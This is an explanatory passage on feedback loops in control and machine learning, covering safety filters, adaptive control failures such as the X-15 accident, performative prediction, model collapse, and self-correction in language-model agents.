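The *Simplex architecture* hands control to a second controller instead of adjusting individual actions. It pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simple, trusted one, and a monitor selects which one controls the system. Engineers originally developed it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems, as *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains. The simple controller doesn't have to do the same job, so a delivery drone's fallback might only be able to hover and land. In the version that *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes, the monitor can also hand control back once the system is safe and stable.

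To set the switching point, the designer computes the states from which the fallback can recover, then allows for how far the system could move before the fallback takes over. In the one-variable loop with pushes of at most 0.1, the fallback can recover from deviations up to 0.5. The learned policy might push by 0.1 in the wrong direction during the next step, so the monitor has to switch when x exceeds 0.33. If the monitor's readings are one step old, the threshold drops to 0.19. If the readings are current but b may be as low as 0.5, the threshold is 0.17.

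If a monitor waits until x is 0.6 to trigger the fallback, the fallback can no longer prevent the violation, even though 40 percent of the distance to the limit remains. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) shows a similar failure in a simulated quadrotor that was about 59 percent heavier than its model specified. An ordinary backup-based filter intervened too late, and the quadrotor broke its altitude limit. A filter that allowed for the error and estimated the unknown parameters in flight kept the quadrotor within the limit.

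For complicated plants, the monitor can recompute the switching decision as it runs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes real-time reachability, which analyses the plant's possible future behaviour within the available computing time.

### Results from recent experiments

Vamsi and colleagues tested their racing filter on 200 new obstacle layouts. They compared the planner alone, the planner with the learned filter, and the planner with a hand-written barrier filter based on a simpler car model without tyre slip or actuator lag. "Unsafe" means the car hit something or left the track.

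| Speed | Filter | Unsafe | Stalled or ran out of time | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m/s | none | 1 | 27 | 172 |
| 3.5 m/s | learned | 0 | 34 | 166 |
| 3.5 m/s | simpler car model | 58 | 20 | 122 |
| 4.0 m/s | none | 12 | 20 | 168 |
| 4.0 m/s | learned | 0 | 31 | 169 |
| 4.0 m/s | simpler car model | 70 | 75 | 55 |

At 4 m/s, the filter with the simpler model caused almost six times as many unsafe runs as having no filter. Vamsi and colleagues attribute this to the filter's inaccurate model, although the two filters also differ in other ways, such as how they define a safe state. The planner alone was unsafe on 12 layouts. The learned filter prevented all 12 unsafe runs without reducing the number of finishes, but the car stalled more often. On those 12 layouts, the learned filter changed the action in 44 percent of steps.

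The learned filter also tolerated some model error. When the researchers reduced the track's friction by 30 percent without retraining anything, the planner alone was unsafe on 7 of 16 layouts and the planner with the filter was unsafe on 1, though this is a small sample. The filter also treats the barrier as a soft constraint, which it may relax when no available action satisfies it, so the absence of collisions in testing does not guarantee that the car will avoid them.

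Several other experiments report large reductions in violations:

- In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), learned policies on a real robot were in an unsafe state 56 percent of the time without a filter. With the filter, the experiments had no violations. This filter slows the robot down near a person but keeps it on its intended path, so the policy is less likely to end up in unfamiliar states.
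- *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) used a camera-based policy trained partly on unsafe demonstrations, which was safe in only 41 percent of runs without a filter. A smooth barrier filter changed the policy's actions by 45 percent less on average than a filter that switched abruptly.
- *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) put a human driver in a real car on an oval track. The filter corrected the driver's steering by up to 0.6 radians, or 34 degrees at the wheels, and kept the car on the track when the driver misjudged a turn.
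- In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026), unfiltered policies broke limits in 0.6 to 7 percent of episodes, and filtered ones never did under nominal conditions. The original filter also required every new plan to improve on the old one by a set amount, and so accepted only 35.7 percent of proposals on a vehicle and 4.4 percent on a robot arm. A more tolerant test raised these figures to 98.3 and 97.1 percent.

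Part of a filter's success can come from additional safeguards. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) reports no quadrotor collisions in 576 simulated runs with a learned barrier, a second check and an emergency brake. With the barrier alone, 5 runs ended in a collision. The check and the brake acted on 2 to 13 percent of steps, and the paper states that neither is certified.

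### Does a filter make any policy safe?

A safety filter can keep any policy within specified limits, but only if it has a valid bound on its model's error, a good estimate of the state, an actuator strong enough to carry out its corrections, and a fallback that works under the same faults. It does not enforce limits that nobody specified.

**The error bound** involves the same trade-off as any uncertainty set. *Readiness Barrier Functions* (2026) tests filters that keep a multirotor's control reserve above a minimum. With model errors of 20 and 30 percent, an ordinary barrier filter let the reserve fall below the minimum, while a robust one did not. At an airspeed of 15 m/s, the airflow changed the rotors' behaviour beyond what the model covered, and every method failed. The robust filter could not certify any flight above 5 m/s. A barrier filter depends on how the action changes the motion.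 Vamsi and colleagues therefore measured their model's error in predicting that effect separately from its overall prediction error, and found a median of 8.4 percent for the effect.

**The state estimate** matters because the filter and the policy often use the same sensors. Suppose the sensor in the one-variable loop reads 0.1 too low and b is 1. At a true deviation of 0.9, the filter receives 0.8 and requires a push of only −0.06, so the next state is 1.02. Adding 0.1 to every reading would fix this only if the designer has a reliable bound on the sensor error. Demonstrations often avoid the problem. In *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a real quadrotor avoided obstacles in three flights, but a motion-capture system in the room measured its state 240 times a second.

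*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) studies small drones that must keep apart when satellite positioning is poor. Giving the policy worst-case estimates of the other aircraft's positions worked better than correcting its actions with a barrier. With the most aggressive barrier setting, near-collisions were almost as frequent as without a filter. The barrier covered only the next step, so its corrections interrupted the multi-step avoidance manoeuvres the policy had learned.

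**Actuator strength** limited the racing filter. At 6 m/s the front tyres reached the limit of their grip, so turning the wheel further no longer had the effect that the filter's one-step calculation relied on. The filter then steered the car into the wall. Vamsi and colleagues conclude that the filter needs to plan further ahead.

The fallback has to work in the conditions that made it necessary. Emergency braking is less effective on the same wet road that made the learned policy fail, and a weak motor affects both controllers. As with redundant sensors, a second copy of a controller does not help against a fault both copies share, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) emphasises fallbacks whose algorithms or sensors differ from the main controller's.

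Many complex robots have no proven fallback, so designers train one. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) found that a learned filter with a learned fallback greatly reduced violations during training, though without a formal guarantee. In *FAITH* (2026), a learned filter became less safe when its training data contained no runs of the fallback policy, possibly because the filter then had to evaluate situations unlike those in its data.

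A good filter can also hide a bad policy. *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026) points out that a system can report zero violations even when its policy keeps proposing unsafe actions, because the filter corrects them. In its tests on simulated buildings, the paper therefore counts violations before and after filtering, and also runs the policy with one protective layer switched off.

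## Updating the model from data the loop has produced

Robust designs and safety filters allow for a model that stays wrong. A system can also correct its model while it runs, using the readings it already collects. This adds a second feedback loop around the first: the model determines the policy, the policy influences which situations arise, and those situations supply the data for the next model. The second loop has its own stability conditions and can fail even if the first was working well.

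### What closed-loop data can reveal

Suppose a program has to estimate a and b in x(t+1) = a x(t) + b u(t) from data recorded while the one-variable loop runs. The true values are a = 1.2 and b = 1. Under the policy u = −1.2x, the next state is (a − 1.2b) x(t) plus any disturbance, so the data depend on a and b only through a − 1.2b, which is zero. It is also zero for a plant with a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, so given the same disturbances, the two plants produce identical data, however long the record is.

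If the program chooses the second plant, its forecasts will be as accurate as the true model's. But in that plant, deviations shrink by 40 percent per step without any control, so switching the policy off looks like an easy way to save effort. If the program did so, deviations in the real plant would grow by 20 percent per step.

Engineers say that a and b are not *identifiable* from such data. Changing the policy solves the problem, because with a gain of 1 the true plant multiplies deviations by 0.2 and the other plant by 0.1. Another solution is for the policy to add small random pushes to its actions. At a gain of 1.2, the next state is then b times the push, plus the disturbance, so b can be estimated. If the pushes are half as large as typical disturbances, estimating b with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 steps, during which the pushes increase the variance of the deviation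 by 25 percent.

Disturbances that last for several steps cause an error in the model that more data won't remove. When a car slows down on a hill, the cruise control opens the throttle, so the recordings show an open throttle together with a falling speed. A program with no information about the slope will underestimate the throttle's effect. In the one-variable loop, suppose each disturbance carries over 60 percent of the previous one, and the program knows a and estimates only b, by ordinary least squares. Its estimate approaches 0.5 instead of 1. The ideal gain for b = 0.5 would be 2.4, but that gain multiplies the real deviation by −1.2 at every step, so the update makes a good loop unstable. Random pushes help here too. They are unrelated to the hill, so the program can estimate b from their effects alone.

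### The simplest adaptive controller

*Adaptive control* means changing the policy's gains during operation. The designer specifies how the plant should respond, and an update law adjusts the gains to reduce the difference between the desired and actual responses. In its simplest form, the law is

rate of change of k = η · w · e,

where w is the signal that the gain k multiplies, e is the difference between the actual and desired output, and η is the learning rate. In the one-variable loop, the desired next deviation is zero, so e is simply x(t+1):

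k(t+1) = k(t) + η x(t) x(t+1).

The gain rises when two successive deviations have the same sign, because the correction was too weak, and falls when they have opposite signs, because the policy overshot. With η = 0.5, an initial gain of 1.2 and an initial deviation of 1, this rule stabilises two loops that diverge under the fixed gain. For b = 0.1, the deviation peaks at 1.11 and then shrinks as the gain climbs to 4.6. For b = 1.9, the gain drops to 0.63 and the deviation almost vanishes within two steps.

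But the learning itself can become unstable. Each update multiplies the gain's distance from its ideal value, 1.2/b, by 1 − ηb x(t)². If ηb x(t)² is above 2, the gain passes its ideal value and ends up farther from it than before. With b = 1.9 and a first deviation of 3 instead of 1, the deviation goes from 3 to −3.2, then −26, then 1,930. With the fixed gain, it would have grown in magnitude by only 8 percent per step. Dividing each update by 1 + x(t)² prevents this instability, as long as ηb is below 2.

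Learning also stops when the plant is quiet. For b = 0.1, the ideal gain is 12, but the updates shrink along with the deviation, so the gain never exceeds 4.6. To learn the true parameters, the system needs *persistent excitation*, meaning signals that keep varying in enough different ways. In a linear plant, one sine wave is enough to determine two unknown numbers, and two waves are enough for four. Good control removes this variation, a conflict that Lippi calls the identifiability trap. A quiet loop can also lead to *bursting*, in which noise slowly moves the estimates among equally good fits until the policy based on them no longer stabilises the plant. The resulting swings provide new information, the estimates recover, and the loop becomes quiet again.

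### Rohrs's counterexample

By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved several adaptive laws stable. Their proofs assumed that the designer knew an upper limit on the plant's complexity and, roughly, how directly an action affects the output. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) argued that real plants never meet these conditions, because every physical system has fast dynamics that the model leaves out.

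The weakness is in the update law, which multiplies two signals, w and e, and accumulates the product. If both contain a sine wave of the same frequency, their product can have a nonzero average, and the sum then grows for as long as the oscillation lasts. A small, steady error can therefore change the gain without limit. According to Rohrs and colleagues, this can happen when the target varies at a frequency where the plant can't follow it exactly, or when a disturbance of any frequency, even a constant one, enters the output. One of their examples of a disturbance is the 60 Hz hum of electrical equipment.

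The standard illustration is a plant that follows dx/dt = −x + 2u for slow motions but also has fast dynamics. In a model that omits the fast dynamics, the policy u = −ky, where y is the sensor reading, is stable at any positive gain k. On the real plant, the loop starts to oscillate once k exceeds 17. Suppose the gain rises at a rate of y² per second and the sensor picks up a hum with an amplitude of 0.1. The hum alone raises the gain by 0.005 per second, which takes it from 1 to 17 in just under an hour. The loop works well for most of that time, but once it starts to oscillate, the oscillation raises the gain even faster.

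Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing adaptive algorithms with confidence. Their explanation of how the instability develops is partly heuristic, and they supported it with simulations. An editor's note to the journal version (Rohrs and colleagues, 1985) mentions years of discussion among specialists and introduces a commentary by Karl Åström.

### The X-15-3 accident

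An adaptive controller had already contributed to a fatal accident. The X-15 was an American rocket plane that flew to the edge of space, where the air is so thin that control surfaces have little effect. The third X-15 had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, that adjusted its gains as the air density changed. On 15 November 1967 the aircraft broke up and its pilot, Michael Adams, died. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014) call it the only accident that has killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

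*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky) reproduced the aircraft's behaviour in a simulation with a detailed model of the MH-96, and proposed a modern adaptive controller with a stability proof. A later analysis, *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr), puts more weight on events outside the controller. It reports that the trouble began one minute after launch, when arcing in an experiment's motor disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The pilot had no reliable control during that time, and ground control kept telling him that the flight looked good despite signs of malfunction.

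The aircraft went into a spin, recovered after three turns, and entered an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to oscillate. It drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed of 26 degrees per second, and the aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. The oscillation would probably not have happened if Adams had switched the system off when he took manual control.

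On this account, the adaptive controller made a possibly recoverable emergency fatal, though it did not start the emergency. The failure also differs from slow parameter drift, because the gain was too high for the speed at which the control surfaces could move. This is much like the rate limit in Stein's simulations of the X-29. Engineers continued to pursue adaptive control. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* reports that the adaptive control planned for the agency's Space Launch System rocket borrows from the X-15.

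### Bounded, slow and paused updates

Several changes to the update law would prevent the failure in the example with the hum. The simplest is *projection*, which keeps the gain within fixed bounds. With a cap of 10, the gain never reaches 17. The designer needs to know a safe range in advance to choose the cap, as when designing one fixed policy for a range of plants.

*Leakage* continually pulls the gain back toward its starting value. If the law subtracts 0.01(k − 1) per second, the hum raises the gain only to 1.5. But if the plant needs a gain of 5, leakage will also undo that learning during quiet periods. A *dead zone* pauses learning while the error is so small that ordinary disturbances could have caused it. This prevents drift, but the policy also stops learning from real errors of that size.

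A lower learning rate keeps the updates from interacting with the plant's fast motions, but it does not stop the drift. If learning is ten times slower, the hum destabilises the loop in about nine hours instead of one.

Proving how much model error such schemes tolerate took much longer than inventing them. The thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* describes practical stability margins as a long-standing open problem. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, offers a solution based on projection for linear plants with a sensor for every state variable. Industry adopted adaptive control before the proofs were complete, and a timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) lists it as widely used there.

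### A neural network that learns in the loop

Lippi studies the same problem for neural networks and distinguishes three errors. The *identification error* arises before deployment, when the training data are collected under an existing controller whose actions are correlated with the disturbances, as in the example of the car on a hill. The *action error* comes from the distribution shift that the trained network causes when it starts to act, as in imitation learning. The *tracking error* is how far the network's parameters lag behind the best ones if it keeps learning, since the best parameters change with the states it visits.

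Lippi also gives a limit on the learning rate. If the plant settles between updates, gradient descent converges to a local optimum as long as the learning rate is below 2/L, where L is the largest curvature of the loss, meaning the fastest rate at which its slope can change as the parameters change. The condition ηb x(t)² < 2 above has the same form.

The experiment uses the simulated wearable joint, whose cubic term is negligible for small movements. A conventional controller first made the joint follow a small sine wave with an amplitude of 0.3 radians for 150 steps. A network with eight hidden neurons then learned the part of the motion that the controller's model did not explain, using the data from those steps. The joint then had to follow much larger movements, with the network's output added to the controller's.

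With the network frozen, 64 of 100 runs diverged. Lippi reports the average errors for the other 36:

| Policy | Mean squared error in following the target |
|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | 0.204 |
| With frozen network | 0.122 |
| With network that keeps learning, limited updates | 0.0044 |
| Same, learning rate too low | 0.71 |
| Same, learning rate too high and no limit on updates | 19.3 |

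The table makes the frozen network look better than it was because it leaves out the runs in which the network failed. Training the frozen network with a method that avoids the identification error did not solve the problem either. Its error was 0.212, and the size of its movements was off by 48 percent. The learning rate also mattered a great deal. When it was too low, the average error was worse than with the frozen network, and when it was too high, the joint was typically more than 4 radians off target.

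A classical adaptive controller stayed bounded with an error of 0.0062, almost as good as the learning network, so the experiment supports adaptation much more clearly than it supports neural networks. The experiment covers one simulated joint, and the convergence theorem does not strictly apply to it because the theorem requires the plant to settle for every fixed setting of the network, a condition the 64 divergent runs violate. Computing L during operation is also impractical, so Lippi caps the size of each update, which he describes as a heuristic.

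### Retraining when people react to predictions

When the plant is a population, the second loop is often routine retraining. For example, a bank predicts which applicants will default and charges the risky ones more interest. The higher interest makes them more likely to default, and the bank trains its next model on the results. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions *performative* if they influence the outcomes they predict, and derive a condition under which repeated retraining converges.

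Let θ be the predicted default rate in percent, and suppose the actual rate is 10 + εθ, where ε is the effect of each predicted percentage point. A model trained on the latest outcomes predicts their average, so

θ(next) = 10 + εθ.

With ε = 0.5, the predictions run 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and approach 20. With ε = 1.1, they run 0, 10, 21, 33, 46, 61, 77, 95, and the next would exceed 100 percent. Each retraining multiplies the prediction's distance from the fixed point by ε, so the predictions converge if the absolute value of ε is below 1.

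The general condition follows from three steps:

1. Changing the model's parameters by some amount D shifts the data by at most εD. The shift is the average distance that data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
2. That shift changes the slope of the loss by at most βεD, where β limits how strongly the slope depends on the data.
3. If the loss curves upward by at least γ everywhere, a slope change of βεD moves its minimum by at most βεD/γ.

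Retraining therefore multiplies the difference between two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges to a single *stable* model, which further retraining leaves unchanged. For squared error, β and γ are equal, which gives the limit of 1 in the example. The argument resembles the small-gain theorem, with ε as the gain of the population and β/γ as the gain of the learner.

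Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any of the assumptions is missing. If the loss lacks a minimum curvature, retraining can alternate forever between two models even when people hardly react to them. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) points out that changing the problem's units does not help, because εβ/γ stays the same. A neural network's loss usually lacks this curvature in the network's parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) relaxes the curvature requirement but makes a different assumption about how the data respond to the model.

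Smaller updates can stabilize retraining when people react to a prediction in ways that make it less accurate. If a traffic service predicts a delay of θ minutes, drivers avoid the road, so ε is negative. With ε = −1.1, full retraining overshoots by more each time, but moving the prediction only halfway to the new estimate makes it settle almost at once. With ε = 1.1, the prediction is self-fulfilling, and half-steps slow its growth from 10 to 5 percent per retraining without stopping it.

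### A stable model is not necessarily a good one

At ε = 0.5, the bank's predicted default rate of 20 percent is correct. But if the bank charged everyone the interest rate it uses for a predicted risk of zero, only 10 percent would default. Retraining won't reveal this, because it only fits the new model to outcomes that the current model helped produce.

A stable model may not have the smallest prediction error. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose chance of heads depends on the prediction. In one version, the chance is 70 percent plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50 percent. The stable prediction is 75 percent, because predicting 75 percent makes the true chance 75 percent. Predicting 83 percent raises the true chance to only 77 percent, but gives a smaller average squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188) because a coin that lands heads more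 often is easier to predict. The distance between the stable model and the one with the smallest error is at most proportional to ε, so it is small when predictions have little influence.

Many decisions use a cutoff, so a tiny change in a prediction can change what happens to a person. This violates the convergence condition. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites data from Wisconsin public schools, where the likelihood of graduating jumps at the cutoff for extra support.

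In an extreme version, students whose predicted chance of graduating is at most 50 percent get help and graduate, and the rest get no help and fail. If the model predicts that a class will fail, the whole class gets help and graduates. A model retrained on that class predicts success, so nobody in the next class gets help and they all fail. Retraining on only the latest class makes the predictions alternate forever, and no single model is stable. Training on all classes so far instead gives predictions of 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and so on, which approach one half.

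Farina and Perdomo prove a general result of this kind for *no-regret* learning methods, whose average loss in the long run is nearly as low as that of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight. If the system picks at random among the models such a method has produced, the mixture is approximately stable, however people respond. Finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable, even when one exists. But a stable system can still perform badly. In the school example, half the classes miss out in the long run on help that would have worked, and the predictions are no better than a coin toss.

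### Predictive policing

Predictions can also change which events get recorded. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, and past records contain 51 offences in one and 49 in the other. Each day the police patrol the district with more records and discover five offences there. After 100 days, the first district accounts for 92 percent of all records, even though crime is still equal.

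*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) analyses a less extreme version, in which each district gets patrols in proportion to its recorded crime. A district with slightly more crime eventually gets almost all the patrols. The paper's remedy is to give a discovered offence less weight the more likely a patrol was to be in that district. This works only if every district gets some patrols, a requirement that is another case of persistent excitation.

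The strength of the effect depends on where the records come from. Residents report burglaries and car thefts whether or not a patrol is nearby, while drug offences mostly enter the records when police look for them. Ensign and colleagues found that, without the correction, using reported crimes weakens the loop but doesn't eliminate it.

Evidence from actual use is mixed. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* cites a 2021 investigation that found the PredPol system disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. The feedback loop did not necessarily cause this disparity, since the original records may already have been biased. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler, 2018) reports a randomised trial in Los Angeles, where patrols followed either an algorithm or human crime analysts. The trial found no significant difference in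 the ethnic make-up of arrests. Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol. Both groups of patrols relied on crime records, so the trial could not detect a bias common to both. It also did not test whether disparities build up over years of retraining.

### Training on model-generated data

Lippi compares his action error to *model collapse*, in which generative models deteriorate when they train on the output of earlier models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned successive generations of a small language model, each on text from the one before. The text got worse from generation to generation, and rare content disappeared first.

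In the simplest version of the loop, each model estimates an average from 100 samples. Suppose the true average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The first model's estimate is typically off by 0.1. If each later model learns only from samples generated by the one before, it keeps the old error and adds a new one, and nothing corrects the estimate. After 100 generations the typical error is 1.

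Two changes to the data keep the error small:

| Training data for each new model | Typical error after 100 generations |
|---|---|
| Only samples from the previous model | 1.0 |
| 90% from the previous model, 10% new real samples | 0.23 |
| All earlier samples, real and generated | 0.13 |

New real samples work like low-gain feedback, removing a tenth of the inherited error in each generation. Shumailov and colleagues likewise found only minor deterioration when they kept a tenth of the original data in each round. By contrast, keeping all earlier samples works because each new batch is a smaller share of the total and so moves the estimate less. The typical error never exceeds 0.13, even though real data eventually make up only a tiny share of the total.

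*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) proved a similar bound for linear regression and found in experiments with language and image models that accumulating data avoided collapse. Developers rarely throw away all their old data, so the worst case is less realistic than the early warnings suggested. But the bound only limits the error the loop adds, so a model trained mostly on old and generated data still needs new observations to keep up if the world changes.

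## Language-model agents as feedback loops

Retraining on generated text is a slow loop, with one round per generation of models. A language-model agent runs a much faster loop within a single task, because before each step it reads what it has already written and the results it has received.

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a program. The plant is the program's files and the computer that runs them. The model proposes commands, and the software around it, which engineers call the *harness*, runs them. The harness also selects the text the model receives and controls when to retry or stop, so the policy is the model and the harness together. The sensor is whatever reports the outcome, such as an error message, a set of automated tests, or a second model that checks the work.

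The roles change when a model revises its own answer without tools. In *CyberCorrect*, Wu, Liu and Shu (2026) treat the model that writes the answer as the plant, an error detector as the sensor, and the repair prompt as the action. They use "overshoot" for a correction that damages a good answer and "oscillation" for an answer that alternates between two versions.

### Where the comparison breaks down

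Many sensor problems have close counterparts in agents. A test that never reaches the faulty line is like a missing reading, and a test with the wrong expected result is like a biased sensor. But judging stability requires measuring the size of a deviation, and programs have no natural measure of it. The number of failing tests is a poor substitute, because deleting one character can make 40 tests fail, while a serious design flaw may make only one fail.

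*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines a run as stable if the expected distance to an acceptable result never increases from one step to the next. Someone has to choose how to measure that distance for each task. If it is the number of failing tests, a run counts as unstable when a good repair temporarily breaks several tests.

An agent also has no known update law like x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + b u(t). The same text can lead to different commands on different runs, and a new version of the model changes the behaviour again. An agent can rewrite a file it has damaged, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

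Averages over many tasks are easier to analyse, because the share of correct answers is a number that researchers can track from one round of revision to the next.

### Repairing and spoiling answers

Suppose a model answers many questions and then revises every answer. If a round of revision repairs a share r of the wrong answers and spoils a share s of the right ones, the accuracy a becomes

a(next) = (1 − s) a + r (1 − a).

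With r = 0.3 and s = 0.1, this is 0.6a + 0.3, which equals a when a = 0.75. Each round multiplies the distance from 75 percent by 0.6. A system that starts at 50 percent rises to 60, 66 and 69.6 percent, while one that starts at 80 percent falls to 78, 76.8 and 76.1. The second system gets worse because, out of 100 answers, it spoils 8 of the 80 right ones in the first round and repairs only 6 of the 20 wrong ones.

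If each round of revision corrects a fraction r of the wrong answers and spoils a fraction s of the right ones, accuracy approaches r/(r + s), and revision helps only if the system starts below that level. With r = 0.3 and s = 0.1, accuracy levels off at 75 percent, but individual answers keep changing, because each round still corrects 7.5 answers in 100 and spoils another 7.5.

An outside test reduces s to zero if right answers never fail it and the model revises only the answers that fail. If the test also catches every wrong answer, and each has some chance of being repaired, accuracy tends to 100 percent.

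Suppose instead that the test also passes a fifth of wrong answers, and that each new attempt at a rejected answer is right 30 percent of the time. Starting from 80 percent, accuracy rises to about 91 percent and stops there, because every answer now passes the test, including the 9 percent that are wrong. The loop has eliminated the measured error but not the actual error, like the cruise control with the misreading speedometer.

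### Measured rates in recent models

The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no convincing evidence that models could correct themselves on general tasks using only their own prompted feedback. Correction worked well where reliable outside feedback was available. Newer models give a more mixed picture. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, had five models revise their answers once without any outside feedback. Their counts of changed answers give the repair and spoil rates in this table:

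| Task and model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Level if the rates stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic formulas, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 94% | 74% | 0% | 100% |
| Logic formulas, Mistral Large | 35% | 65% | 50% | 6% | 89% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro | 84% | 85% | 25% | 3% | 88% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% | 34% |
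| Expert exam questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% | 14% |

In the logic task, the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. Finding them is hard but checking them is easy, so the model can act as its own sensor. On the multiple-choice reasoning questions, Claude Haiku's initial accuracy was almost exactly the level implied by its rates of correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones, so revision changed many answers but hardly affected accuracy. On the exam questions, its revised answer was right 23 percent of the time when the first had been right and 12 percent when the first had been wrong, so the second answer was not much better than a fresh guess.

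The last column is extrapolated from one round. Repair rates would probably be lower in later rounds, because the questions that are still wrong tend to be harder. Across all models combined, revision significantly improved results on every benchmark that Stav and colleagues used. Within one collection of reasoning tasks, revision helped more where answers were easier to check (rank correlation 0.65), although language models rated how checkable each task was.

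A model can also revise too readily, like a controller with too high a gain. In a word-association game, Claude Haiku changed its first clue in about 99 percent of turns and scored worse than it did without revision. The wording of the prompt also affects how readily a model revises. In *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), the question "Are you sure?" made GPT-5.2 abandon 4 of 20 correct answers, while a critique that didn't suggest the earlier answer was wrong caused no such changes. Twenty cases are too few to estimate the rate reliably.

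The harness can also keep or reject each revision. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) studies this choice. If the harness blocked 80 percent of the harmful revisions in the first example and 20 percent of the useful ones, r would fall to 0.24 and s to 0.02. Accuracy would then approach 92 percent instead of 75 percent.

Wu and colleagues' system uses this idea. It rolls back to the previous answer if the detector's error score rises, and stops once the score barely changes. In tests with GPT-4, now an old model, removing the rollback raised the share of tasks with overshoot from 8 to 16 percent. However, the same detector triggers the rollback and measures the overshoot, so this comparison can't reveal errors that the detector misses.

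### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent's earlier mistakes stay in the text it reads, where they can affect its later steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured this with a simple task. The model receives a list of words with a number for each. Each turn, it gets one word and has to add that word's number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

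With a constant error rate of 1 percent per turn, a model would have a 50 percent chance of completing 69 turns without a mistake. In the experiment, however, the error rate rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Very large models also got worse when the history contained errors. After an error-free history they were nearly perfect at turn 100, so the length of the text was not their main problem.

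Suppose a language model errs on 1 percent of turns after a clean history, and each percentage point of errors in its history adds g percentage points to its error rate. The study did not estimate g, but if g is below 1, the rate settles at 1/(1 − g) percent, which is 2 percent when g is 0.5 and 10 percent when g is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, the rate keeps rising until nearly every turn is wrong. The same mathematics describes the bank's self-fulfilling default predictions.

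However, when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, in "thinking" mode, they were as accurate at turn 100 after a completely wrong history as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for success instead of continuing the pattern in the text, or that dropping earlier turns' reasoning from the text may help. The models' written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

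For models without this mode, removing old turns from the text reduced the effect, but asking them to check their own answers did not eliminate it. Removing old turns is not always possible, because an agent on a real task may need the information in them. The result for thinking models comes from one model family on an addition task, so it does not show that newer agents are immune in long, realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic agent benchmarks, including web shopping and household tasks in a text simulation.

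### When the checker is late

A checker takes time, and the agents may have moved on before its correction arrives. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analyses this with an equation in which each correction is proportional to an old error:

e(t+1) = e(t) − α e(t − d).

Here e is the error, α is the strength of the correction and d is the delay in rounds. This is the delayed loop from the section on sensors, with a plant whose deviation doesn't grow by itself, so the loop is stable for α up to 2 without delay, but only up to about 0.285 with a five-round delay. At α = 0.5, an error of 1 halves every round if there is no delay. With a five-round delay, it swings to −2.25, then to about 4.6, and the swings keep growing.

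In an experiment with six language models, groups of three agents estimated the answers to eight numerical questions. A separate program that had the correct answers used the equation to calculate each suggested correction. The agents' instructions were to follow this suggestion and the other agents' estimates, and not to use outside knowledge. At α = 0.5 and a delay of five, the average estimate went clearly both above and below the correct answer in at least 96 percent of runs for five models, and in 58 percent for the sixth. Without delay, this happened in at most 4 percent of runs for any model.

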